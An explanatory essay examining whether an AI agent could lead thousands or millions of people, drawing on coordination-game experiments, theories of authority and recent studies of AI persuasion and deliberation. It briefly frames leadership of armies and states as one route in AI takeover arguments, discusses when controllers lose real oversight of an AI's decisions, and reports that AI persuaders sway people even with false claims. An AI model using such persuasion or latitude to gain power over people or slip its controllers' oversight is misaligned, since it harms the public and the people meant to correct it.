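# Can a non-human agent lead large-scale human coordination?

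## What it means for a non-human agent to lead people

An agent leads a group when that agent's decisions direct what the group's members do together. Nearly all leaders of large groups have been people or bodies of people, such as councils and boards. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now make plans, talk with very many people at once and act for long periods without supervision. These abilities raise the question of whether a non-human agent could get thousands or millions of people to act together.

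*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, cites Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". An agent in this sense does more than answer typed questions. The words "its own" matter here, because a system that only carries out its owner's agenda may direct many people without leading them.

The question matters for the long-term future because large human groups exercise most of the power in the world. The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. A head of state's power rests almost entirely on other people, such as the soldiers, tax officials and judges who act on her decisions. Larger groups can also do things that smaller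 ones cannot. Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan (2018), in *Real-time Internet Control of Situated Human Agents*, give warfare as a clear example of returns that increase with group size. An agent that could direct armies, states and large firms would therefore have their power without owning any weapons or factories, and some arguments about an AI takeover rely on this route.

### Leaders and followers

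A leader is an agent whose decisions determine what a group does because the members follow them. A follower is someone who acts on a decision because the leader made it, and not only because they are paid or forced to. Large-scale coordination is joint action by thousands of people or more, too many to know or watch one another.

Herbert Simon wrote in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another's decision guide him "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". Weber defined obedience in nearly the same way. A follower in this sense may agree with the decision, but he would have acted on it even if he had been mildly against it or had no opinion. In a later definition, quoted in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), Simon added that a worker accepts the boss's choice only within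 an "area of acceptance", a restricted set of actions. Leadership can be broad or narrow, depending on how large that set is.

These definitions don't require the leader to be wise or charming. *Conformity and Influence* (Goldbaum, 2018) analyses a model in which all the players start out identical and everyone gains from doing what the others do. The leader knows no more than anyone else, and she holds the position because the others organise themselves around her. In the model in *Leadership and Information* (Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin, 2007), the leader has no special talents either, only exclusive access to information. These results are about idealised rational agents, so they prove little about real crowds, but they do show that "leader" can name a position in a group without specifying what sort of thing may occupy it.

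Several other ways of getting people to act superficially resemble leadership, and pay is the most common. Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *The Nature of Leadership* distinguishes managers, who are appointed by their firms, from leaders, who depend on their followers' acceptance. One person can be both. A warehouse worker who packs boxes only for the wage is not following a leader. But if she stays on unpaid during a storm because the shift manager has decided that the stock must be moved to higher ground, she is following him.

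Leadership is harder to separate from force, and the literature disagrees about where to draw the line. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin 1998) distinguishes leadership from authority because people follow a leader voluntarily but obey authority under coercion. For Weber, every true relation of authority, including military discipline, contains some minimum of voluntary submission. Weber's view fits large groups better. A conscript who would be court-martialled for deserting can still be a follower, though a man with a gun at his back is not. Large-scale coercion also needs people to carry it out. Weber observed that directing a considerable number of people normally takes a staff who will reliably carry out orders, and that a staff bound to its chief by material interest alone is relatively unstable. A tyrant can use the police to terrorise a population but needs something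 besides terror to keep the police obedient, so rule by force still involves some leadership as long as human beings do the enforcing.

An adviser offers a recommendation, and someone else weighs it and decides. Software can gain more authority than an adviser has without any change to the program. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI system that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, the staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations are default assignments, and employees must justify departing from them. The second office's own rule gives the output authority, so employees who comply because of that rule may be following the management rather than the software.

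*Cognitive and Social Adaptations for Leadership and Followership* (2006) ties leadership to solving coordination problems, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do. Prestige alone is not enough, so Charles Darwin's great standing as a scientist did not make him a leader in this sense. A leader must also select one course among several, and the group would have taken another course if the leader had selected it. A church bell solves a coordination problem by getting a village to the same place at the same hour, but it isn't a leader because it doesn't select the place or the hour.

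### Five cases

A traffic light meets only part of the definition. Drivers stop at red whether or not they see a good reason to, even when no other car is in sight. But the light makes no decisions. Engineers chose its timing, a legislature made red mean stop, and the drivers' area of acceptance contains only two actions, stopping and going. If anyone leads the drivers, it is the public authority behind the rule.

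A navigation app that routes most of a city's drivers chooses among alternative routes, and its choices change from minute to minute. Drivers mostly take its routes without checking them because each expects to get home sooner. Drivers who know that a bridge is closed will ignore the app without feeling that they have broken from a group. The app is giving advice on a very large scale, and coordination is a by-product. If it directed some drivers to a slower road for the sake of the rest, and they took it because that was the decision, they would be followers in that one narrow matter.

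A market price coordinates more people than any general does, but it does not lead them. When the price of wheat rises, farmers plant more of it and bakers look for substitutes. Nobody decided on the price, and each person responds to it for his own gain. Komai and colleagues model groups whose members act together by choosing to follow someone, rather than through markets or contracts. A dominant firm that can set its own price comes closer to leading but still does not lead. Weber held that a bank strong enough to force other banks into a cartel does not have authority over them for that reason alone. It would have authority once it could give them orders and expect them to comply whatever the orders were.

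The president's AI adviser is harder to classify. If the president weighs its recommendations and rejects some, she leads with the system's advice. If she signs whatever it proposes, she has become a human proxy, meaning a person who leads in public while an artificial agent makes the decisions. Citizens still follow her instructions because they come from her. The system then directs the country without having followers of its own, and it could lose that position when she leaves office.

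A general leads on every count. Troops advance on orders they think unwise, accept a wide range of orders, and would have retreated if the general had decided to retreat. But a general also has superiors who can countermand him, and an artificial leader usually would too.

### The controller and the attribution test

The controller of an artificial agent is the person or firm that can instruct it, alter it or switch it off. Suppose the members of a political movement take their daily instructions from an AI system, and the firm running the system reads each instruction before it goes out and would replace any it disliked. The members are following the firm, even if they sincerely believe they are following a machine. The attribution test generalises from this case. If the controller would have overruled any decision it disliked, the controller leads and the machine is its instrument.

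The firm need never have intervened. Pettit (2026) makes a parallel point about freedom in *Domination and Subordination*, arguing that an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking out on politics, but lets her speak, is still ultimately in charge because she speaks only with his permission. Pettit's standard is stricter than the attribution test because the power to interfere at will is enough to put someone in charge, whether or not they would use it. By his reasoning, an owner who could switch a system off but would stand by anything it decided, out of devotion or laziness, remains in charge. The attribution test implies that this owner does not lead, because the owner's preferences make no difference to what the group does.

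The same test applies to humans. A government that would countermand any military move it disliked is leading the war, and its general is an instrument. In practice, though, governments have no opinion about which ridge a battalion should take, and the general leads on such matters. An AI system could have similar latitude wherever its controller has no preference, but it would be a leader only if people followed it.

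The answer is less clear when the controller knows too little to object to anything. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate investigate a set of possible projects. The superior has probability *E* of learning which project suits her best, and the subordinate has probability *e* of learning which suits him best. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal because she might pick something worse herself. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If, for illustration, *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate decides in 81 per cent of cases. If the two favour the same project six times in ten, about 32 per cent of all cases end in a choice that she would have rejected had she been informed.

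She would have overruled any decision she disliked if she had full knowledge, but not with the knowledge she actually had. What she would have done with her actual knowledge is the better guide to who is steering the group. This matters a good deal for AI systems, whose controllers may face thousands of decisions an hour. Aghion and Tirole expect overload and urgency, among other conditions, to shift real authority downwards.

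The fact that a controller has never overruled an agent is weak evidence that the agent is independent. In the late 1970s, many people thought the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, had escaped the control of Congress. Critics of such agencies pointed to how rarely Congress held hearings about them. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran (1982) replied that hearings would be just as rare if an agency did exactly what Congress wanted, since the threat of sanctions would be enough. They tested whether the commission's choice of cases moved with the political preferences of the senators who oversaw it, and found that a more liberal subcommittee voting record went with a larger share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law. One could test an AI system in a similar way, by changing what its controller wants and watching whether its decisions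 change. Even for human agencies, Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2009) found no consensus among scholars on how to define or measure autonomy.

Some systems have several controllers. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of AI agents in workplace teams, describes uncertainty over who controlled the agent and who could give it feedback. If three firms can redirect a system only by agreeing, and they dislike different decisions, every contested decision stands and none of the firms leads. A company may also not know that its software is directing a movement. Pettit argues that someone who does not know he has the means to interfere does not, strictly, have the power to do so, and the same would hold for that company. Or a controller may be able to override the machine's decisions but be deterred because a million members would leave if it did. In such cases it makes more sense to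 ask who led on a particular decision than to look for one overall leader.

### Could it, would people follow, and should they?

Whether a machine could lead depends on its capacities. A leader must have followers, so the question is whether the system has what the role requires, given people who are willing to follow. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that this can't be answered in the abstract, because different roles require different things. Emptying a stadium requires less than holding an alliance together through a long war. Whether people would follow a machine is a factual question about human beings, and whether they should is a moral and political question about who is entitled to direct others and who is responsible for the result.

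Whether a non-human agent can lead people, whether they follow it and whether they should follow it are separate questions. Suppose a flood will reach a city of two million people in two days. An AI system can work out when each district should leave and by which road, send every household its instructions and revise them as the roads fill up, so it could lead the evacuation. But the residents might stay put, waiting to see what the neighbours do or to hear from the mayor, and then the system leads nobody. Perhaps they should have followed it, if nobody else had a workable plan and each hour of delay caused more deaths. Now suppose that, a few floods later, the residents follow the system out of habit and gratitude, even when it tells them which candidate to vote for. The system can lead them and they do follow, but few people would say that they should.

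## How a leader gets a large group to act together

The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how high a dyke to build on his own land. The sea comes in wherever the dyke is lowest, so building high is wasted work if even one neighbour builds low. Everyone wants the same thing and nobody gains by cheating, but they can still end up with low dykes because each doubts that the others will build high. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) retells the story to introduce its experiments on leaders.

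### The minimum-effort game

The economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned this kind of problem into a laboratory game. Each player in a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earns, in cents:

60 + 20 × the group's lowest effort − 10 × the player's own effort

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 130 cents. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 70. A player who chooses 7 while the rest choose 1 earns only 10. Once everyone has settled on the same number, no player can earn more by changing theirs alone. Choosing one number higher costs a player 10 cents without raising the minimum, while choosing one lower saves 10 cents but reduces the minimum, which costs the player 20. The game therefore has seven stable outcomes, and all the players would prefer the one where everyone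 chooses 7.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment in which undergraduates at Texas A&M University played a game for real money in groups of 14 to 16. Players began with widely different efforts, but within ten rounds 72 per cent had dropped to 1, the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free for some groups, and 96 per cent of those players reached 7, the highest level, by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the old payoffs, 84 per cent fell to 1 within five rounds. So the students understood that high effort was better for everyone, but they gave it up because they couldn't count on every other player to choose it.

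Pairs did much better. With the same payoffs and a fixed partner, 90 per cent of players reached 7 within seven rounds.

### Why size matters so much

Suppose a leader has asked everyone to choose 7, and a player is deciding between 7 and 1. Choosing 1 earns him 70 cents whatever the others do. Choosing 7 earns him 130 cents if all the others choose 7, and 10 cents if any of them chooses 1. If *p* is the chance that all the others choose 7, choosing 7 earns him an average of 130*p* + 10(1 − *p*) cents, which is more than 70 only if *p* is above one half.

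Suppose each of the others follows the leader with probability *q*, independently of the rest. In a group of *n* people, the chance that all *n* − 1 others follow is *q*ⁿ⁻¹, which has to exceed one half.

| Group size | How likely each other person must be to follow |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 79.4% |
| 10 | 92.6% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99993% |

In a large group, whether it has a thousand members or a million, the player must expect fewer than about 0.7 people, on average, to ignore the leader. This means he must believe that probably no one will ignore the leader.

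Lowering the cost of effort gives only limited help in a large group. Cutting the cost of each step from 10 cents to 1 cent lowers the required *p*, the probability that all the others follow, from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. But in a group of 1,000, each of the others must still follow with a probability of 99.7 per cent.

These sums simplify the game in several ways. Real players can hedge with a 3 or a 4, and a colleague who chooses 4 does less damage than one who chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when his least willing colleague chooses 4 earns 70 cents, the same as if he had chosen 1 himself. The sums also assume that the player cares only about his average earnings in a single round. A dislike of risk would make him less willing to choose 7, while a dislike of letting people down or a hope of encouraging others in later rounds would make him more willing.

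Whether followers decide independently matters more than any of these. If either all of them follow the leader or none do, a 51 per cent chance that they follow is enough in a group of any size. A leader who can't make individuals more reliable can still succeed by making them more likely to decide alike.

Organisations can also change who depends on whom. If 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten, and each person's result depends only on their own team, the required probability falls from 99.93 per cent to 92.6 per cent. This may be part of why armies have platoons.

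### Tasks that are less fragile

Few large undertakings fail when one part fails, as a dyke does. A general strike can succeed with some workers still at their desks, and a currency survives if a few shops refuse it. Getting a plane ready to leave is an exception, because it can't go until the slowest ground crew has finished.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil later ran experiments that tied earnings to the group's median effort instead of its minimum (*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, 1991). One low-effort player in a group of nine could no longer lower everyone's earnings. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, players converged completely on the initial median within five or ten rounds. A leader who influenced the opening round could therefore expect her influence to last.

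A larger group can even help if the task can succeed without everyone. Suppose a job needs nine people in every ten, and each person follows the leader with a probability of 92 per cent. For someone who takes part, the chance that the job gets done is about 84 per cent in a group of ten and about 99 per cent in a group of 1,000, because the share who follow is likely to be closer to 92 per cent in the larger group. That person may then be tempted to stay at home and let the others do the work, a problem that doesn't arise in the minimum-effort game.

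The limit in the table applies to tasks that one person can ruin, not to large-scale leadership in general. For most political and military purposes, a leader needs a large fraction of the group to follow her, and her followers need to expect that this many people will.

### Focal points and common knowledge

The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome a "focal point" if people expect one another to choose it because it stands out. Two friends without phones who lose each other at a fair will probably both walk to the main entrance, even if another place is closer or more comfortable, because each expects the other to think of it. A leader can make an outcome stand out just by naming it.

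The choice of signal hardly matters, as long as everyone reads it the same way. Crawford considers drivers who meet at a crossing and coordinate only if one goes and the other stops. If nothing distinguishes their roles, the only stable pattern has half the drivers going and half stopping, so only half of the meetings go well. A light that shows green to one driver and red to the other lets them coordinate every time. In the model, the light would work equally well if red meant "go" and green meant "stop".

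A signal works best when it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose a factory manager wants 1,000 workers to choose high effort and writes to each of them privately. Each worker knows what she wants, but not whether the others got a letter or whether they think he got one. If she reads the same words out at an assembly, each worker can see the others listening. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies create common knowledge, and Dewan and Myatt (2008) suggest in *The Qualities of Leadership* that a leader can do the same.

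Publicity isn't always enough. In the 1990 experiments, everyone heard the rules together, and anyone could see that 7 was best for all. Crawford explains that this wasn't sufficient because a player also needs to believe that all the others will probably think the right choice is obvious to everyone. Similarly, the workers at the assembly know that they have all heard the speech, but they don't yet know that they will all act on it.

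### Clarity and judgement

When several people are trying to lead, the group also has to settle on one of them. Dewan and Myatt model a political party whose members want to back the best policy and to back the same one as each other. Nobody is certain which policy is best, and the members learn about it from their leaders' speeches. A leader with good judgement tends to have an opinion close to the truth, and a clear leader's words mean the same thing to everyone who hears them.

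Let κ² be the variance of a leader's errors of judgement, and σ² the variance of the members' misunderstandings of her. Let π, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that members put on finding the best policy as opposed to staying united. In the model's equilibrium, a leader's influence is proportional to:

1 / (πκ² + σ²)

The factor π reduces the weight on a leader's errors of judgement but not on her errors of communication, because a clear leader who is wrong still unites her party around one policy. If she is unclear, her followers scatter even when her judgement is right, which leaves them both divided and further from the right policy.

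Suppose members understand Anna perfectly, but her opinions have an error variance of 1. Ben is always right, but members' understanding of what he says has an error variance of 1. If members care equally about policy and unity, Anna's score is 2 and Ben's is 1, so she has two thirds of the influence. If they put nine tenths of the weight on unity, her share rises to ten elevenths.

Dewan and Myatt concede that this comparison may be inappropriate because it treats a unit of bad judgement as equivalent to a unit of confusion. Even if this objection holds, clear speakers gain influence relative to unclear ones as members care more about unity. In an earlier draft, Dewan and Myatt (2007) let members choose how to divide their listening time and found that members listen only to the few clearest speakers. If members care only about unity, the clearest speaker gets the whole audience and becomes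 a "de facto dictator". If they also care about policy, a speaker can lose listening time by being too clear, because people grasp her message quickly and move on to someone else.

Dewan and Myatt describe the word "leader" in their model as a label for an informative signal, and they note that the signals could include members' own research or their conversations with one another. A newspaper could have the same place in the equations, and so could an AI system that most of the members consult, because the equations require only a source that many people hear and understand in the same way.

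The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of leading. Its leaders share the members' aims and never lie, whereas a real leader can be clear and dishonest. Members also lose only by straying from the party's average, so one stubborn person does the others almost no harm. The model is therefore a good guide to who will lead a group that is ready to follow somebody, but it is less useful for understanding how to rescue a group whose members have lost confidence in one another.

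### What human leaders achieved in experiments

*The Illusion of Leadership* (Roberto Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001) tested whether a speech could get such a group to coordinate. After two or three rounds of a minimum-effort game, a randomly chosen participant became the leader and read out a prepared statement urging the others to coordinate. According to Cartwright and colleagues, the speech worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

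Even the success with pairs is doubtful evidence for leadership, because pairs almost always coordinate without a leader. The speech may have made little difference at either size. Participants tended to credit or blame the leader for results that depended more on group size. In a second experiment, which Weber and colleagues described in a 1996 working version of the paper, large and small groups both coordinated efficiently, so a group of ten is not always too large to coordinate.

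In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2007) had players act as employees of an imaginary firm. Without a manager, the employees invariably slid into low effort. A manager then tried to raise their effort, either by increasing the reward for coordinating or by sending messages. Messages worked better than higher rewards. The most effective managers asked for a specific, high level of effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and implied that the employees were being well paid.

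*Communication, leadership and coordination failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2017) reports less encouraging results. The experiment put 252 students into groups of four and used a harsh version of the game, with efforts from 0 to 40 and payoffs of 200 + 6 × the lowest effort − 5 × one's own. Each player earns 240 points if the whole group chooses 40 and 200 if it chooses 0, so a player who chooses 40 instead of 0 could gain 40 points or lose 200. By the reasoning used above, each of the other three players must be about 94 per cent likely to follow for choosing 40 to be worthwhile. This makes a group of four roughly as hard to lead as a group of twelve in the 1990 game.

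The experimenters chose each leader at random. Some leaders suggested an effort to the group, and others made their own choice first, where everyone could see it. Introducing a leader to 27 groups that had already fallen to zero prompted 48 of the 108 players to try a higher effort. The improvement didn't last, and ten rounds later all 27 groups were still at zero. Groups with a leader from the start did somewhat better. After ten rounds, 9 of these 28 groups were above zero, compared with 3 of the 35 that had started without a leader.

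The followers' plans explain why groups failed. Dong and colleagues asked each follower in advance how he would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. Most planned either to match the leader or to choose zero whatever the leader did. In groups that started without a leader and later got one who made suggestions, about 30 per cent of followers said at first that they would choose zero even if the leader asked for 40. By the last round, about 75 per cent said so. Even at the starting rate, three followers picked at random would include at least one such person about two times in three. A single unresponsive follower was enough to ruin a group, because if he chose zero, it made sense for the leader and everyone else to choose zero too.

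The leaders were also partly to blame. When they suggested an effort above zero, they themselves chose a lower effort about 44 per cent of the time. In 22 of the 58 groups with leaders, a different choice by the leader would have raised the group's minimum effort in her first round.

Cartwright and colleagues blamed leaders even more. They used the 1990 payoffs with groups of four, and one player committed to an effort level before the others chose. Some groups did well, but most stayed inefficient. Leaders who had volunteered did no better than leaders picked at random. The two studies may disagree about blame because a follower who needs 79 per cent confidence in each other player is easier to persuade than one who needs 94 per cent.

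Leading by example has a further weakness in large groups. A leader who goes first gives each follower one fewer person to worry about. In a group of four with the 1990 payoffs, this cuts the confidence a follower needs in each of the others from 79 to 71 per cent, but in a group of 1,000 it makes no noticeable difference. In a group that large, her example can work only by convincing each follower that it has persuaded the others.

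Brandts and Cooper's experiments suggest that a leader can help a group that has lost confidence, though Dong and colleagues' results might seem to show the opposite. The managers in Brandts and Cooper's experiments could give reasons and raise the reward, while the leaders in Dong and colleagues' harsher study could only send or choose a number. The content of a leader's message appears to matter, not just whether the leader sends one.

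All these players wanted the same outcome, but Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, studied a manager and two employees who gain by acting alike but disagree about what to do, and who know things that the manager doesn't. Advice from the manager helped little. The group did best, capturing about half of the possible gains, when the manager made the decision after all three had chatted freely. Employees hardly ever lied in these chats, although they could have gained by lying, and Brandts and Cooper don't know why.

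None of these experiments involved thousands of people, so applying their results to large-scale leadership is extrapolation. The leaders were also weak. They were mostly students with no record of success and no staff, and they knew their followers for about an hour. A famous general or an elected president starts with far more advantages, including a public that already expects people to obey her.

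### What followers expect of one another

These models don't require the leader to be human. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the followers sat in cubicles, and the leader communicated with them only through a number on a screen. A computer program could have sent the same number. The followers' response would then have depended on what they believed about its source and, most of all, on what they thought the other followers believed.

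A person could trust a machine completely and still be right not to follow it. Suppose he is one of ten people playing the 1990 game, and a machine with an excellent record asks everyone to choose 7. He thinks each of the other nine has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a machine. The chance that all nine comply is then about 39 per cent, so he should choose 1. The others may reason the same way about him, in which case nobody would follow the machine even though all ten trust it.

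Expectations can also help a machine lead. In Goldbaum's model, the leader holds her position only because the others have organised themselves around her, and a machine could hold a position for the same reason. If people come to believe that everyone else follows a certain system, each of them has a reason to follow it too, even if he thinks its judgement is mediocre. Only experiments with computer leaders can show whether people actually expect one another to follow one.

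## Communication: speaking to millions and listening to them

A human leader can talk to only a few of her followers in person. If a president gave each of a million citizens ten minutes, working eight hours a day, every day, she would need 57 years. Leaders of large groups therefore broadcast one message to everybody or pass it down through deputies. Deputies can answer questions, which a broadcast can't, but they make mistakes, and some change the message to suit themselves. If each person in the chain briefs ten others, a message needs six retellings to reach a million people. Even if each retelling is accurate 95 per cent of the time, about a quarter of the followers end up with a wrong version.

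A leader also has to learn what her followers know and want, and their reports pass through the same deputies on the way up. An AI system could hold a separate conversation with every follower at once, so it could speak and listen without deputies.

### How persuasive AI systems are

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system against human persuaders. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some people worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might be unhelpful.

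Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. Without any persuasion, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, because people working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right and the persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often. Claude's lead was larger when the persuaders argued for wrong answers. Accuracy on those questions fell to 62 per cent with a human persuader and 55 per cent with Claude. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the humans.

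Claude's advantage also shrank, from about 13 percentage points at the start by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders did equally well throughout. When quiz takers remained confident of the right answer despite Claude's argument for the wrong one, their later compliance dropped from about 73 to 61 per cent. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no significant difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it matters for leadership because leaders have to deal with the same people many times.

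Newer models have been compared with much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people and several leading AI systems. In the experiments on opinion, each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The shifts in rating below are relative to people who had chatted about something non-political.

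| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

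The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In a speech or a face-to-face meeting, no one can communicate faster than people can talk, so the AI's advantage may be smaller there.

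Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate money. Eighteen canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6, and each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. All of these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A known and trusted leader might do much better than a champion debater typing to a stranger.

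### From a changed mind to a follower

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When donors got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much they gave.

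Earlier experiments, reported by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the early part of this decline and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. An AI leader would probably have to keep talking to its followers, which it could do far more cheaply than a human. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would make a change of opinion last.

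On Simon's definition, a follower acts on a decision whatever he thinks of its merits, so even a lasting change of opinion doesn't make someone a follower. Someone who decides that a railway is worth building after reading thirty facts about it from a chatbot supports the railway because of the facts, and may reject the same chatbot's plan for a hospital the next week. A leader who had to persuade people of every decision would have no followers in Simon's sense. These experiments didn't test whether people who had talked to the AI for months would carry out a decision that it hadn't explained, which would be a better test of leadership.

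Getting people to act may also take different skills from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points.

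The comparison covers only 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and eight in the second, so it could have missed a modest link between opinion and action. The more useful finding for leadership is that the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Many followers of a human leader also agree with the aim already and are waiting for someone to prompt them to act. An AI may be well suited to prompting them, although signing takes far less effort and risk than joining a strike or a battle, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation.

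### What skilled leaders do in conversation

Leaders have to find out what people know as well as persuade them. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, studied leaders whose main task was to find out what their teams knew. Each team had a leader and three followers and worked on a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down. Every member held some clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to draw them out before giving an answer. Each of the 249 leaders led several human teams and several teams of AI agents. All the leaders were human, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI can lead people.

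Leaders one standard deviation above the average solved 53 per cent of the problems, while those one standard deviation below it solved 10 per cent. Good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams, and said "we" and "us" more often. The number of words they used made no difference.

In the debating experiments, by contrast, the AI systems seem to have won by producing more words and more claims. A system that is good at filling a conversation with facts might still be bad at finding out what its followers know, though a designer could train it to ask questions. The study also doesn't establish that asking questions made the leaders better, since good leaders may just ask more of them.

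Weidmann and colleagues found that people who led human teams well tended to lead AI teams well too, with a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. But a leader's expressions of positive feeling went with better results only when the followers were human. An AI leader would have human followers, so practice on other AI systems might not teach it this part of the job.

### Listening to a large group

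The best-known attempt to have an AI listen to a group and report what its members have in common is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two versions of Chinchilla, a language model that was already old by then. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
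2. One model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. The other model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select the statements that the group will see.
5. The members rank these statements themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

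The voting rule keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It also uses how people rank the drafts rather than how strongly they feel about them, which makes it harder to gain influence by exaggerating.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators, one picked at random from each of 75 groups. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats a skilled negotiator. In other experiments, group members' views moved closer together after they used the machine, but not when they only read one another's opinions.

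A leader could use something like the Habermas Machine to learn what a large group wants, though the machine itself isn't a leader, because nobody has to act on its statements. The paragraphs in the experiments averaged 65 words. If a million people each wrote one, a human leader would need about two years of full-time work to read them.

The 2024 experiments used small groups, even for a virtual citizens' assembly drawn from a representative sample of the British public. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue that the same method could in principle serve very large groups. They point out that platforms such as Pol.is already take input on a large scale. Its users submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups users who vote alike. This scales well because voting is quick, but a leader can't learn much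 about people's reasons from their votes.

Human attention then becomes the scarce resource. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion changes. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A leader who relied on them would be listening to predictions about her followers, and a follower might never find out that his representative had misjudged him.

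People who talk to an AI may also differ from those who don't. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI was running it, and sceptics about AI were especially reluctant. Suppose half of a population likes an AI leader and half distrusts it, and 80 per cent of the first half answer its questions but only 40 per cent of the second. Two thirds of the answers will then come from supporters, and the AI may overestimate its popularity. It could correct for this if it knew how many sceptics had not answered, but sceptics may not want to give it that information.

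*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, in which people reason freely and don't have to end up agreeing. Maximising consensus also carries a practical risk, because a statement that everyone can accept may leave out the disagreement that will later split the group. A leader would do better to ask for the main objections as well as the common ground.

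### Private messages and common knowledge

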